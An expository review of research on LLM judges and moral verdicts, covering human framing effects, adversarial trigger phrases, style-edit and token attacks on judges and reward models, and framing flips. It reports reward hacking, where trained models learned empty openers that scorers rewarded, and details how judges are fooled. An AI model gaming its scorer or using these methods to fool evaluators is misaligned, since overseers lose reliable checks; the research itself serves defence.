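The standards give different results when applied to particular changes. The table shows what each standard implies for a judge that has already reached a verdict.

| Change | Human panel | Reflection | Invariance | Correct ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk about the weather | Keep the verdict | Keep it | Keep it | No guidance |
| The same reasons in another order | Depends on the order the panel saw | Keep it | Keep it | No guidance |
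| "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | Probably more blame | Depends on what the sentence reveals | Depends on whether it is relevant | No less blame, if the reaction was wrong |
| A newly disclosed emergency | Change it | Change it | No guidance | No more blame for breaking the promise |

Weather is the easiest case, but only when it is irrelevant to the judgment. Rain doesn't matter in a dispute about a wedding guest list, but it matters a lot if someone left a friend waiting outside for two hours. An automatic tool that treats every mention of weather as trivial will sometimes change morally relevant facts by accident.

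Tennant and colleagues compare a model whose verdict changes with the order of the reasons to one that gives 4 for 3 + 1 but 5 for 1 + 3. The comparison is fair when one message contains both reasons and nothing suggests that either is more important. It is weaker in a longer conversation, because the order can itself be informative. Someone who raises an objection after hearing the advice may be signalling that the objection matters to them, or trying to change the model's verdict, as Tennant and colleagues note. A change caused by order within a single message is therefore clearer evidence of error than one caused by order across several messages.

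Van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited posts from people asking whether they were in the wrong, adding sentences such as "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way." A habit of losing one's temper is a plausible reason for more blame. But if the reaction was justified, having done it before is no reason for blame, and a judge that becomes harsher may be responding to the confessional tone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva expect verdicts to stay the same when an edit, such as a change from first to third person, preserves the dilemma, but say that edits that add a confession like this combine new evidence with rhetorical packaging. Two reviewers agreed that all 100 edited posts in a sample kept the core conflict, but an edit can do that and still add a relevant fact. One way to separate the two effects would be to have a neutral witness report the same habit and see whether the verdict still changes.

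With the emergency, a judge makes a mistake if it doesn't change its verdict. But a judge that responds properly to emergencies will also respond to invented ones. This gives attackers a method they don't have in vision, where a slight change to the pixels is never a reason to see a dog. The judge's verdict on an invented emergency would be reasonable given the story, and its mistake would be about what happened.

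### How far people's own verdicts move

The human panel is a weaker standard because people often fail the invariance standard themselves. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave people dilemmas in which one group or another would die. Half the participants read about whom they would kill and half about whom they would save. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced their choices. The order of the dilemmas changed the pattern of answers when the dilemmas were all of one kind, but had no major effect in two other series.

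In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one problem, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A would certainly save 200 of them, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Both programmes save 200 people on average. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. A second problem, about a nuclear meltdown, had the same structure.

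When the options described deaths, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the options described people saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%, so philosophical training made no detectable difference.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested order effects in the trolley problem, which compares ways of killing one person to save five from a runaway vehicle. Participants read about switching the vehicle to a track where it would kill one person, and about pushing someone into its path. When they read about the switch first, 24% rated the two acts as morally equal, compared with 45% when they read about the push first. The order effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or had held a stable opinion about them before the study.

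The researchers instructed half of the participants to reflect, to consider other ways of describing each case, and to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases as the other participants and were less likely to rate the two cases as equal (39% against 54%). So reflection changed their answers but didn't make them less dependent on order or wording. This is evidence against measuring reflective endorsement by asking experts to think for a minute, but it is weaker evidence about what months of argument would do.

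Some of these shifts might be reasonable. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, and "600 will die" to mean at least 600, it makes sense to prefer the certain option in the first wording and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because experts would presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, so the effect should be smaller among them. They leave open the possibility of another rational explanation.

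Demaree-Cotton argues that framing effects are less alarming overall than individual results suggest. If 90% of people call an act right in one wording and 20% do in another, a randomly chosen person has a 70% chance of having given a different answer under the other wording. She applied this method to a series of published experiments and found that, where framing had a significant effect, people had an 80% chance on average of giving the same verdict either way. She considers that good enough for an initial, revisable trust in moral intuitions, although she admits that she has no strong view on where to draw the line. She also expects smaller effects for everyday convictions, because most of these experiments used strange dilemmas on which people had no firm views.

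The 80% warrants caution, partly because Demaree-Cotton left out studies that asked people what they would choose rather than whether an act was right. By her method, the philosophers' answers to the disease and meltdown problems would be only 53% stable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman consider those answers moral judgments, since the participants were deciding what to do when other people's lives were at stake.

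Comparing separate groups can also miss people who move in opposite directions. Suppose 60% of one group call an act wrong, and 50% of another group call it wrong when it is worded differently. That 10-point gap could arise even if half of people would change their minds, with 30% switching from "wrong" to "right" and 20% switching the other way. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparing separate groups can't accurately estimate how many people change their judgment, and they gave the same people both versions of each case instead. Researchers who test language models also give the same model both versions, and its flip rate counts switches in both directions. A 20% flip rate for a model is therefore not equivalent to a 20-point gap between two groups of people.

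In the disease problem, the panel standard conflicts with invariance. Most philosophers choose the gamble in one wording and the certain option in the other, so a model that gives the same answer to both will be marked wrong on one of them. A panel is still useful when its majority verdict stays the same across wordings, but researchers have to check this before they treat its verdicts as correct answers.

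### Can values be wrong by their own lights?

Human framing effects are also relevant to a dispute about whether people's values, and not only a model's copy of them, are vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, thinks they probably are, because machine-learning systems go wrong on adversarial and unfamiliar inputs and he sees no reason to expect human values to be different. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what people most want might in effect be searching for inputs that trick them, such as moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

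A critic asked how a person's values could be wrong. An image classifier is wrong when its label doesn't match what people see or what is in the picture, but a person's values are themselves the standard. The critic argued that if there is an objective morality, developers should aim for that rather than people's values. The critic accepted that values can be inconsistent or change over time, but saw those as separate issues.

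Dai replied that human values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations. Outside it they give more or less random answers, and it seems wrong to treat those answers as what a person really values. The critic doubted that "random" was a fair description, arguing that every basic value is arbitrary, because if one value is justified by another, the other is the basic one. Faced with two completely alien situations, the critic would expect to feel indifferent rather than rank them at random. If an argument did lead the critic to rank them, it would probably be by changing the critic's beliefs about the consequences, as it might for someone unsure whether to spend money on schools or hospitals.

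Dai answered that some values are more arbitrary than others, and that a value with a deep philosophical justification is less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting your brain. Dai also suggested that people apply their values to a mental model of the world, and that an adversarial input could corrupt this model. For example, an ineffective charity may succeed by misleading donors about how much good a donation does. This example partly supports the critic, because the donors' mistake is about facts. It also shows that someone can reverse a person's choice between two charities without changing their values.

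Others in the discussion hoped that careful reasoning would protect people from such tricks. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can fail in the same direction, and cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where human manipulators had already succeeded. An AI that searched harder for weaknesses could do more. A commenter on the online essay *ironing out the squiggles* similarly suggests that adversarial training won't be enough, and thinks we would need to understand how philosophical reasoning works before we could find and correct such errors. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give a different reason to distrust current values as a standard. They discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines them.

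The critic has a strong case when a person's values are strange but consistent, because then only an outside standard could show them to be wrong. The case is weaker when someone agrees that wording shouldn't matter but still changes their verdict when the wording changes. That person has made a mistake by a rule they accept, so we can call it a mistake without appealing to an objective morality.

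Someone can be fooled by an input that misleads their values and notice later. One participant overlooked this possibility when suggesting that there might be no real problem. The participant argued that either people can never recognise such inputs, so nobody can solve the problem, or they can, so they are immune. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, each subject answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and the wording influenced the second answer less than the first.

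## Trigger phrases, typos and writing style

Adding unrelated words to the end of an essay, misspelling a word or italicizing a line gives a judge no reason to raise the essay's grade. These edits are the closest equivalent in text to pixel noise in images. They also avoid most disputes about which details are relevant, because hardly anyone would defend a score that rose because of gibberish. Style is less clear, since a rewrite that makes an answer easier to read may also make it better.

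The main studies of such edits attack models that score quality, compare answers or check correctness. They leave moral verdicts untested.

### One phrase for every text

*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) was the first study of adversarial attacks on LLM judges. It covered attacks on both pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison. The judges rated machine-written summaries and chatbot replies, either for overall quality or for a single attribute such as consistency.

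An attack on an image classifier normally calculates a new change for each picture. Raina and colleagues wanted one phrase that a cheat could add to any text, so they looked for the phrase δ that gives the highest average score over many texts:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s(x_m + \delta)$$

Here x_m is one of M texts, and s is the judge's score for that text with the phrase at the end. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there would be 10^16 possible four-word phrases, far too many to test. The researchers therefore built the phrase greedily, adding one word at a time and keeping whichever gave the highest average score. Four rounds would take only 40,000 trials, but a greedy search can miss words that work only in combination. The search used just 40 summaries or 24 replies.

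It ran on FlanT5-xl, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. On a scale of 1 to 5, a four-word phrase raised the average score for overall quality from 3.73 to 4.74 for summaries and from 2.93 to 4.63 for replies. Nearly every text with the phrase ranked first among the texts it was compared with. In pairwise comparison, a text's average chance of winning rose from 50% to between 51% and 57%, depending on the task.

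Raina and colleagues suggest that a pairwise judge was harder to fool than a pointwise one because it always compares the altered text with an unaltered one. A phrase only has to raise one score to fool a pointwise judge, but to fool a pairwise judge it has to make the altered text win whatever the other text is.

FlanT5-xl was also a worse judge when scoring pointwise, which could explain part of the gap. For the overall quality of summaries, its pointwise scores correlated at only 0.25 with human ratings, compared with 0.55 for its pairwise judgments. But for replies the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.36 and 0.39, and the pointwise judge still did far worse under attack. A stronger search might have found better phrases against the pairwise judge, so the results show only that it resisted this search method.

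An attacker often can't run thousands of trials on the real judge. Raina and colleagues therefore tested whether phrases found on FlanT5-xl also fooled the larger models Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5. Phrases that raised scores for the continuity of a dialogue worked on nearly all of them. Phrases for overall quality transferred less well, and those for summaries had mixed success. GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable to shorter phrases, possibly because the later words in the longer ones exploited quirks of FlanT5-xl. The researchers tested transfer only for pointwise scoring.

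### Fifteen attacks on the same judges

Phrases of this type did badly in a later comparison. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks, including this greedy search, against four judges of machine translation, and covered both pointwise and pairwise judging. Each attack started from a deliberately poor answer that the researchers had checked by hand. Attacks that searched the vocabulary for effective words transferred poorly, and on average the judges' scores fell relative to the quality of the text. Every search had a fixed limit, so a longer one might do better.

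The most successful attack, which inserted a fixed template with instructions to the judge, succeeded in 94.55% of pointwise cases and 51.06% of pairwise cases. Because the template instructs the judge, these rates don't measure how judges respond to meaningless edits.

The two rates are also a poor guide to whether pairwise judging is safer, because success means different things in each. A pointwise attack succeeds if the score rises by more than a separate measure of the text's quality does, so moving a bad answer from 2 to 3 out of 10 can count. A pairwise attack succeeds only if the judge prefers the bad answer to the reference answer. In another of the team's tests, seven attacks succeeded against GPT-5 an average of 83% of the time under the pointwise definition, but raised its scores by only about 1.2 points out of 10. The pairwise rate also includes any mistakes the judge would have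 made without an attack. The ranks that Raina and colleagues report are better evidence for pairwise judging, because they apply one measure to both methods.

Li and colleagues also gave the judge more candidates to choose from. The attacked answer then came first less often, with the sharpest drop between two candidates and three. Some of that drop is expected by chance, because a judge choosing at random would pick a given answer half the time from two candidates and a third of the time from three.

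The wording of a judge's instructions can affect its vulnerability as much as the choice of model, so a vulnerability figure for a model means little without the prompt. Under one attack, Mistral-7B preferred the bad translation in 37.5% of cases with plain instructions and in 96.25% with more detailed instructions from a popular benchmark.

The comparison also covers eight kinds of task. Averaged over three attacks and four pairwise judges, the success rate was 74% for summaries of computer code, 70% for summaries of text, 35% for translation, and between 28% and 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues think that summaries are easier to attack because the judge has to balance partly subjective qualities, whereas a mathematical answer is right or wrong. If so, judgments of quality may be more brittle than judgments of correctness. Another possible explanation is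 that a bad summary is closer in quality to the reference than a wrong mathematical answer is, which would leave the attack a smaller gap to overcome.

In one case, meaningless padding seemed to work, though inconsistently. Li and colleagues took a single flawed answer, optimised it against a commercial judging service from Alibaba, and then added repetitive, irrelevant text of different lengths. The answer's score varied between about 4 and 8 out of 10. On a second version of the service, it fell to about 1 at two lengths but was about 8 at another. These swings come from one answer and follow no clear pattern, so they are better evidence that the service is erratic than that an attacker can control it.

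### What a typo does to the input

Unlike pixel noise, a typo that a reader barely notices is often a substantial change to the model's input. A language model receives text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, rather than as letters. A familiar word is often a single token, but a typo can break it into several rare fragments, which changes the sequence of inputs.

An attacker can select typos on purpose, as Tamber and colleagues did with a search that keeps whichever typos raise a reward model's score. Li and colleagues didn't test typos, but they tested re-tokenization, a defence that also changes how the text splits into tokens, though it leaves the words the same. On machine translation, it reduced the success of attacks from about 60% to 17%, but by the researchers' measure it preserved only 30% of the judges' normal scoring on harmless texts. So judges' scores can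 depend heavily on how the text is split into tokens, which readers never see. Accidental typos wouldn't necessarily raise a score, because random damage could just as easily lower it.

### Near-empty answers that pass as correct

Zhao and colleagues discovered by accident that judges accept near-empty answers. They were training a language model, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge comparing each response with the correct answer. The responses shrank to openers of fewer than 30 tokens, phrases that announce a solution without giving one, but the judge kept accepting them.

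The team then tried ten triggers on five sets of questions. Some triggers were punctuation marks or a blank space, and the others were openers in several languages. None is a correct answer, so every YES is an error. The table gives each judge's average acceptance rate across the triggers and its highest rate for any one trigger on any one set of questions.

| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
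| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to check answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, with added examples of openers | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last row is the team's own defence, a form of adversarial training. They had GPT-4o mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled it NO, and added these to 160,000 ordinary examples. Most of the improvement over the untrained Qwen2.5-7B came from the ordinary examples, although the untrained model also had a different prompt. The extra examples mainly helped with the worst cases, and barely changed agreement with people in normal judging (0.90 compared with 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

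None of the ten triggers appeared in the added examples, and the new model resisted punctuation as well as openers, so it learned more than a list of forbidden phrases. But the researchers had fixed those ten triggers in advance, so the test wasn't an adaptive attack. They also found new triggers by automatically searching for phrases similar to a known one, including a phrase that GPT-4o accepted as an answer to 16% of primary-school arithmetic problems.

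Larger judges aren't necessarily safer. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters accepted few triggers and judged well, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted more. The smallest model accepted the fewest, but it agreed with people too rarely to be useful as a judge. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts raised Qwen2.5-7B's average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%, but lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's from 66.8% to 50.9%.

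One proposed explanation, described by Al Masoud and colleagues, is that judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of checking the response, and that larger models do this more. A judge that has worked out the right answer might output YES for its own solution. If so, hiding the question should help by leaving the judge nothing to solve. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the correct answer, its acceptance of triggers fell from 88% to zero on primary-school arithmetic and from 54% to zero on hard competition problems. On a set of open-ended questions it fell only from 62% to 50%, so something else must be involved there.

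The explanation also predicts more errors on questions that the judge can solve easily. GPT-4o fits this prediction, with error rates of 21.5% on the arithmetic and 3.6% on the competition problems. Claude 4 Sonnet shows the opposite pattern, with 4.7% and 28.2%. A single cause is therefore unlikely to explain every judge's errors.

### Scoring the steps of a solution

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Like the models Zhao and colleagues studied, these judge correctness, but their input is only the question and the steps so far, without the correct answer for comparison.

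The researchers first reworded solutions, made them longer or shorter, or changed the order within a step, all without changing the mathematics. None of these edits moved the average score from either of two 7-billion-parameter scorers by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then ran a white-box search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to competition problems. To see whether the tokens worked more generally, they added them to eight other flawed solutions:

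| Scorer | Score without the tokens | Score with 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack was very effective against the smallest scorer but had little effect on the two larger ones. The test used only eight solutions, so the small changes for the larger scorers may be due to chance. The tokens that worked were mostly formatting marks and connecting words from mathematical writing.

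How a scorer combines its step scores may matter as well as its size. Skywork's score for a solution is the score of the last step, so an attacker can add text at the end, right before the model gives that score. Qwen's is the lowest step score, so the attacker has to raise the scores of all the weak steps.

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a small language model to earn high scores from two of these scorers. With the Qwen scorer, the model learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, which introduced a solution without giving one. The scorer gave this sentence full marks, although the model solved none of the problems. The same kind of opener came to dominate the outputs in Zhao and colleagues' training run, which used a different judge and task.

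With the small Skywork scorer, the trained model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions, with an average score of 0.641 on new problems. When the researchers reworded these and kept the mathematics, the average dropped to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so wording accounted for

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

of the gain. This seems to contradict the earlier result that rewording hardly matters. But the first test reworded ordinary solutions with no aim in mind, while training had selected the wording for its effect on the score. Images show the same contrast between random noise and a calculated change of the same size. The comparison isn't exact, because the first test used the larger Skywork scorer.

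### Learning which style a judge likes

Researchers already knew that LLM judges favour longer answers, lists and certain kinds of formatting. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that deliberately exploits these biases. Yang and colleagues compiled eight style edits and wrote a program that learns which ones a particular judge rewards. The attack is black-box, using only the judge's scores, and allows 25 tries per answer. It applies to both pointwise and pairwise judging of quality.

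The program treats the choice of edit as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who faces several machines has to divide the money between the one that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. Each round of the attack goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the best versions of the answer found so far.
2. Convert the question and the answer into a list of numbers x that represents their content.
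3. Choose an edit, and have a helper language model apply it without changing the meaning.
4. Send the new version to the judge and record how much the score changed.
5. Update the estimate for that edit, and keep the new version if it is among the best.

For step 3, the program chooses the edit b with the highest value of

$$x^{\top}\hat{\theta}_b + \alpha\sqrt{x^{\top}A_b^{-1}x}$$

The first part is the edit's estimated gain, based on earlier rounds. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the program tries the edit on similar answers, and α sets the bonus's weight. Suppose making an answer longer has an estimated gain of 0.4 points and a bonus of 0.1, while changing its tone has an estimated gain of 0.2 and a bonus of 0.5. The totals are 0.5 and 0.7, so the program tries changing the tone. If this achieves nothing, the estimated gain and the bonus for that edit both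 fall, and the program goes back to making answers longer.

The attack succeeded more than 65% of the time and raised scores by an average of 1.3 to 2.0 points on a 9-point scale, depending on the judge. The five judges included Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The attack also worked on factual questions, where style should make no difference.

Success here means any score higher than the original, which is an easy target over 25 tries. If a judge had a 10% chance of giving a higher score when it simply read the same answer again, the chance of at least one higher score in 25 readings would be

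$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%$$

The size of the gain is therefore more informative than the success rate. Yang and colleagues also ran a control that had the same number of tries but only polished the text. It gained less than the full attack, so luck with repeated scoring can't explain the difference.

The attack's learning contributed less than its range of edits. In a test on AI-written research papers, choosing edits at random achieved 84% to 92% of the full attack's gain against four of the judges, and 42% against o3-mini. The gains were about 2 points for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but half a point or less for the other three.

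It is harder to say how many of these higher scores are errors. According to an automatic check, most edited answers kept over 90% of their original meaning. But a longer answer may include a useful explanation, so a human reader might prefer it too. Yang and colleagues started from answers that were already good, which leaves less room for real improvement but doesn't rule it out.

Nearly all the judges gave higher scores to longer text and to text with italics. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qwen judge gave higher scores to text with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave it lower scores. Edited answers that fooled one judge often failed on another, so a second judge from another developer might catch some of these attacks. In image recognition, by contrast, attacks often transfer between networks.

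The standard correction for length and headings estimates how many points such features add to a score and subtracts them. Applying it had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits preferences too subtle for the correction to measure.

Reward models have stylistic weaknesses too. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs that contained a sound answer and one altered to exploit a flaw in the scorer. On average, the models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. Some did much worse when the alteration removed hedges such as "probably". One model scored the sound answer higher in only 21% of those pairs and another in 40%, both below the 50% expected by chance. Removing a hedge can make a claim stronger than the evidence supports, so scoring the altered answer higher is a more serious mistake than favoring a purely stylistic change such as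 italics.

### Why meaningless text can raise a score

Part of the explanation may lie in how a language model produces a one-word verdict. After reading everything, the model has a final internal state h, a list of often several thousand numbers. It multiplies these by one set of weights to score the word YES and by another set to score NO. Which of the two wins depends only on the sign of

$$(w_{\text{YES}} - w_{\text{NO}}) \cdot h$$

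This is a weighted sum, like the linear cat classifier and the last layer of a reward model. It measures the state along a single direction. Anything that pushes the state far enough in that direction produces a YES, even if it has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct.

In a simplified example, a judge's state has two numbers: match, for how well the response matches the correct answer, and look, for how much it looks like the start of a careful solution. The judge computes 2 × match + look − 1.5 and accepts the response if the result is positive. A wrong answer in ordinary prose, with a match of 0 and a look of 0.5, scores −1, so the judge rejects it. An opener with a match of 0 and a look of 2 scores 0.5, so the judge accepts it.

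This arithmetic applies to any model with such a final layer, but it doesn't explain why a particular phrase moves the state that way. One hypothesis is that models learn to rely on fluency and format because correct solutions in their training data tend to be fluent and tidy. Those features would then mislead a model when someone supplies them without a solution. The retraining by Zhao and colleagues fits this hypothesis, because it taught the model to give no credit to an opener alone.

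Fluency can't be the only clue, because some effective strings aren't fluent. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a paper on flipping two-way verdicts, lists effective strings of two to five tokens, many of which are fragments of program code or formatting marks.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that today's process reward models detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. Their rewording test can't distinguish the two, because the reworded solutions were still fluent and a pure fluency detector would have scored them the same as the originals. Changing the numbers in a question while leaving the solution alone is a better test, since the solution reads just as well but is now wrong. This change lowered the Qwen scorer's average by 0.85 and the larger Skywork scorer's by 0.45, so both were checking at least some of the mathematics. Inserting an unfounded assumption into a step lowered the Qwen average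 by 0.78 but the Skywork average by only 0.15.

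## Framing: the same facts told or asked about differently

Framing is a change in how someone tells a fixed set of facts or asks about them. "I shouted at my sister" and "the main person shouted at their sister" are two frames for one event, and a user can ask whether the shouting was wrong or acceptable. Adding that the sister had shouted first isn't framing, because it gives the judge a new fact. A verdict that flips when only the frame changes fails the invariance standard, as people's verdicts often do. But few rewordings change only the frame, so it is often unclear what flipped a verdict.

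### Retelling a quarrel

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested framing on their 2,939 Reddit posts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that took no part in the judging, wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Three had surface edits, such as deleting a background sentence or adding one about the weather. Two were retellings, one in the first person without the forum's slang and one in the third person. The other six added a persuasive cue, such as the narrator saying that friends agreed with them. Four models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered posts. The table shows how often a model's verdict on an altered post differed from its usual verdict on the original.

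| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Persuasive cues | Retellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute the flips from surface edits largely to noise, because the 7.5% flip rate is within the range of the models' noise floors. But the two numbers measure slightly different things. The noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs of the original did not all agree. A flip means that one new verdict differs from the majority of those three runs, which happens by chance less often than a disagreement among the three.

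Suppose a model blames the narrator of a post 90% of the time and the other party 10% of the time. Three runs will disagree with probability 1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27%. A fourth run will differ from the majority of the first three only 12% of the time. If the less common verdict has probability q, the two quantities are

$$\text{three runs disagree} = 3q(1-q)$$

$$\text{flip by chance} = q(1-q)\,\bigl(1 + 4q(1-q)\bigr)$$

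For models that waver between two verdicts, the chance flip rate is always between a third and two-thirds of the noise floor, so an average noise floor of 8.3% implies a chance flip rate of about 3% to 6%. Surface edits probably have an effect, but only of a few percentage points. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose flip rate of 7.3% is above even the looser noise floor. DeepSeek's flip rate of 8.2% could be entirely noise.

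Retellings flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far too many to be noise. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models treat narrative perspective as morally informative. But the first-person retelling flipped 21.3% of verdicts even though it hardly changed the perspective, since the original posts were already in the first person. The third-person retelling flipped 27.3%, only six points more.

Much of the effect may come from the instructions, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed along with the text. They told the models to decide whether the narrator was "the asshole", the forum's own term, in the originals, but asked whether the author was "in the wrong" in the first-person retellings. Someone can be in the wrong without being an asshole, so a model could answer the two questions differently without contradicting itself. Using the same question for every version would show how much the retelling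 itself matters. The rewriting could also have altered the facts slightly. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that even a careful retelling can change how deliberate an action seems.

### Changing how the model must answer

Changing the instructions can flip a verdict even when the story stays the same. In a separate test on 1,200 original and altered posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared three ways of asking for a verdict: asking for the verdict before the explanation, asking for the explanation first, and putting the instructions in the system message, a separate field that developers use for standing instructions. These methods agreed with each other only 67.6% of the time. On the unaltered posts in this sample, moving the instructions to the system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's.

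Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that how the question is asked matters more than anything they changed in the stories. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they chose the 1,200 posts so that each of four verdicts was equally common. GPT-4.1 had therefore blamed everyone or no one in half the sample, and such verdicts flip easily. In the full collection, 56% of the verdicts blamed only the other party, and these flipped about 9% of the time. The same changes to the instructions would probably flip fewer verdicts on a typical set of posts.

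In a fourth condition, the models received the post with no instructions. They gave no verdict in 21% of replies and blamed only the narrator in 9%, compared with 38% when they had to give a verdict first. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice instead. The exact figures are uncertain because another language model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts, and it agreed with human raters only about half the time. But the drop in blame is large and suggests that a model's severity in a moral test may partly come from being told to act as a judge.

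Four models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts on the same 1,200 posts. In their written reasoning, they checked their conclusions more often on posts where their verdicts were unstable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take this as a sign that ambiguous stories prompt the checking, rather than that checking makes verdicts less stable.

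### Ambiguous cases and persuasive cues

Verdicts flipped more often in ambiguous cases. Those that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable, though the exact rates are unclear because the paper gives both 30% and 54% for verdicts that blamed no one. Models were also about twice as likely to flip on posts they already judged inconsistently as on posts where they were nearly certain, which fits the idea that only judgments with a small margin change sides. Testing the same models on clear-cut stories would therefore make them look much more robust.

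Most flips (58%) changed whether the narrator was at least partly to blame. The rest only redistributed blame, for example from the narrator alone to everyone.

For the persuasive cues, the direction of the flips is more informative than the rate, because noise should produce flips both ways. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated unaltered posts, 15 flips went towards blaming the narrator and 20 went away from it. Cues meant to make the narrator look guilty, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", caused 1,931 flips towards blame and 601 away from it.

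Cues meant to clear the narrator caused 1,404 flips towards blame and 938 away from it. In one post, the narrator had tried to talk their girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed no one. After Gemini replaced the narrator's closing question about whether they were at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed the narrator.

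Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. That may explain the tea case, although the edit also deleted a sign of doubt, and a narrator who has doubts may deserve a milder verdict. The evidence across all posts is weaker, because the retellings, which contained no persuasive cue, also flipped more verdicts towards blame (1,852) than away from it (1,254). The ratio was almost the same for the cues meant to clear the narrator, so those cues may have had little effect in either direction.

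### "Should" and "should not"

Negation seems to be a cleaner test than retelling a story, because a judge that agrees someone should rob a store ought to disagree that they should not. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) put 14 dilemmas to 23 models in four wordings and collected 39,975 decisions to agree or disagree. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he knows of a store that would be easy to rob.

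Elkins and Chun count a model as endorsing the robbery if it agrees that he should commit it or disagrees that he should not. The table shows endorsement rates averaged over all 14 dilemmas, using the robbery as an example of the wording.

| Wording | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models | Small open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store | 25% | 31% | 29% |
| He should not rob the store | 40% | 27% | 80% |
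| He should save his daughter even if he must rob the store | 34% | 34% | 46% |
| He should not save his daughter if he must rob the store | 61% | 49% | 97% |

For each model and dilemma, Elkins and Chun subtract the lowest of the four rates from the highest. A model scores 0 if it always supports the robbery or always opposes it. The average was 0.52, or 52 percentage points. Small open models averaged 0.81 and the two commercial groups each averaged 0.36, but individual models varied widely. GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71. Grok 4.1 scored 0.48 without reasoning and 0.23 with it.

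Negation explains only part of this. The third and fourth wordings also mention the daughter, and a model may reject "He should not save his daughter" because it sounds callous. Between the first two wordings, which are the fair comparison, the small open models still changed by 51 points, but the averages for the commercial groups changed by only 15 and 4. Large changes in single dilemmas can cancel out in such averages. On the robbery dilemma, the endorsement rate of US commercial models rose from 40% to 98% when Elkins and Chun added "not".

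Small open models disagreed with "should" 71% of the time and with "should not" 80% of the time. They mostly rejected both statements, so the 80% doesn't mean that they favour crime. Elkins and Chun suspect that the models react to "rob the store" and ignore the "not". A habit of disagreeing would produce the same numbers. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports research in which language models answered "no" to moral dilemmas more often than "yes".

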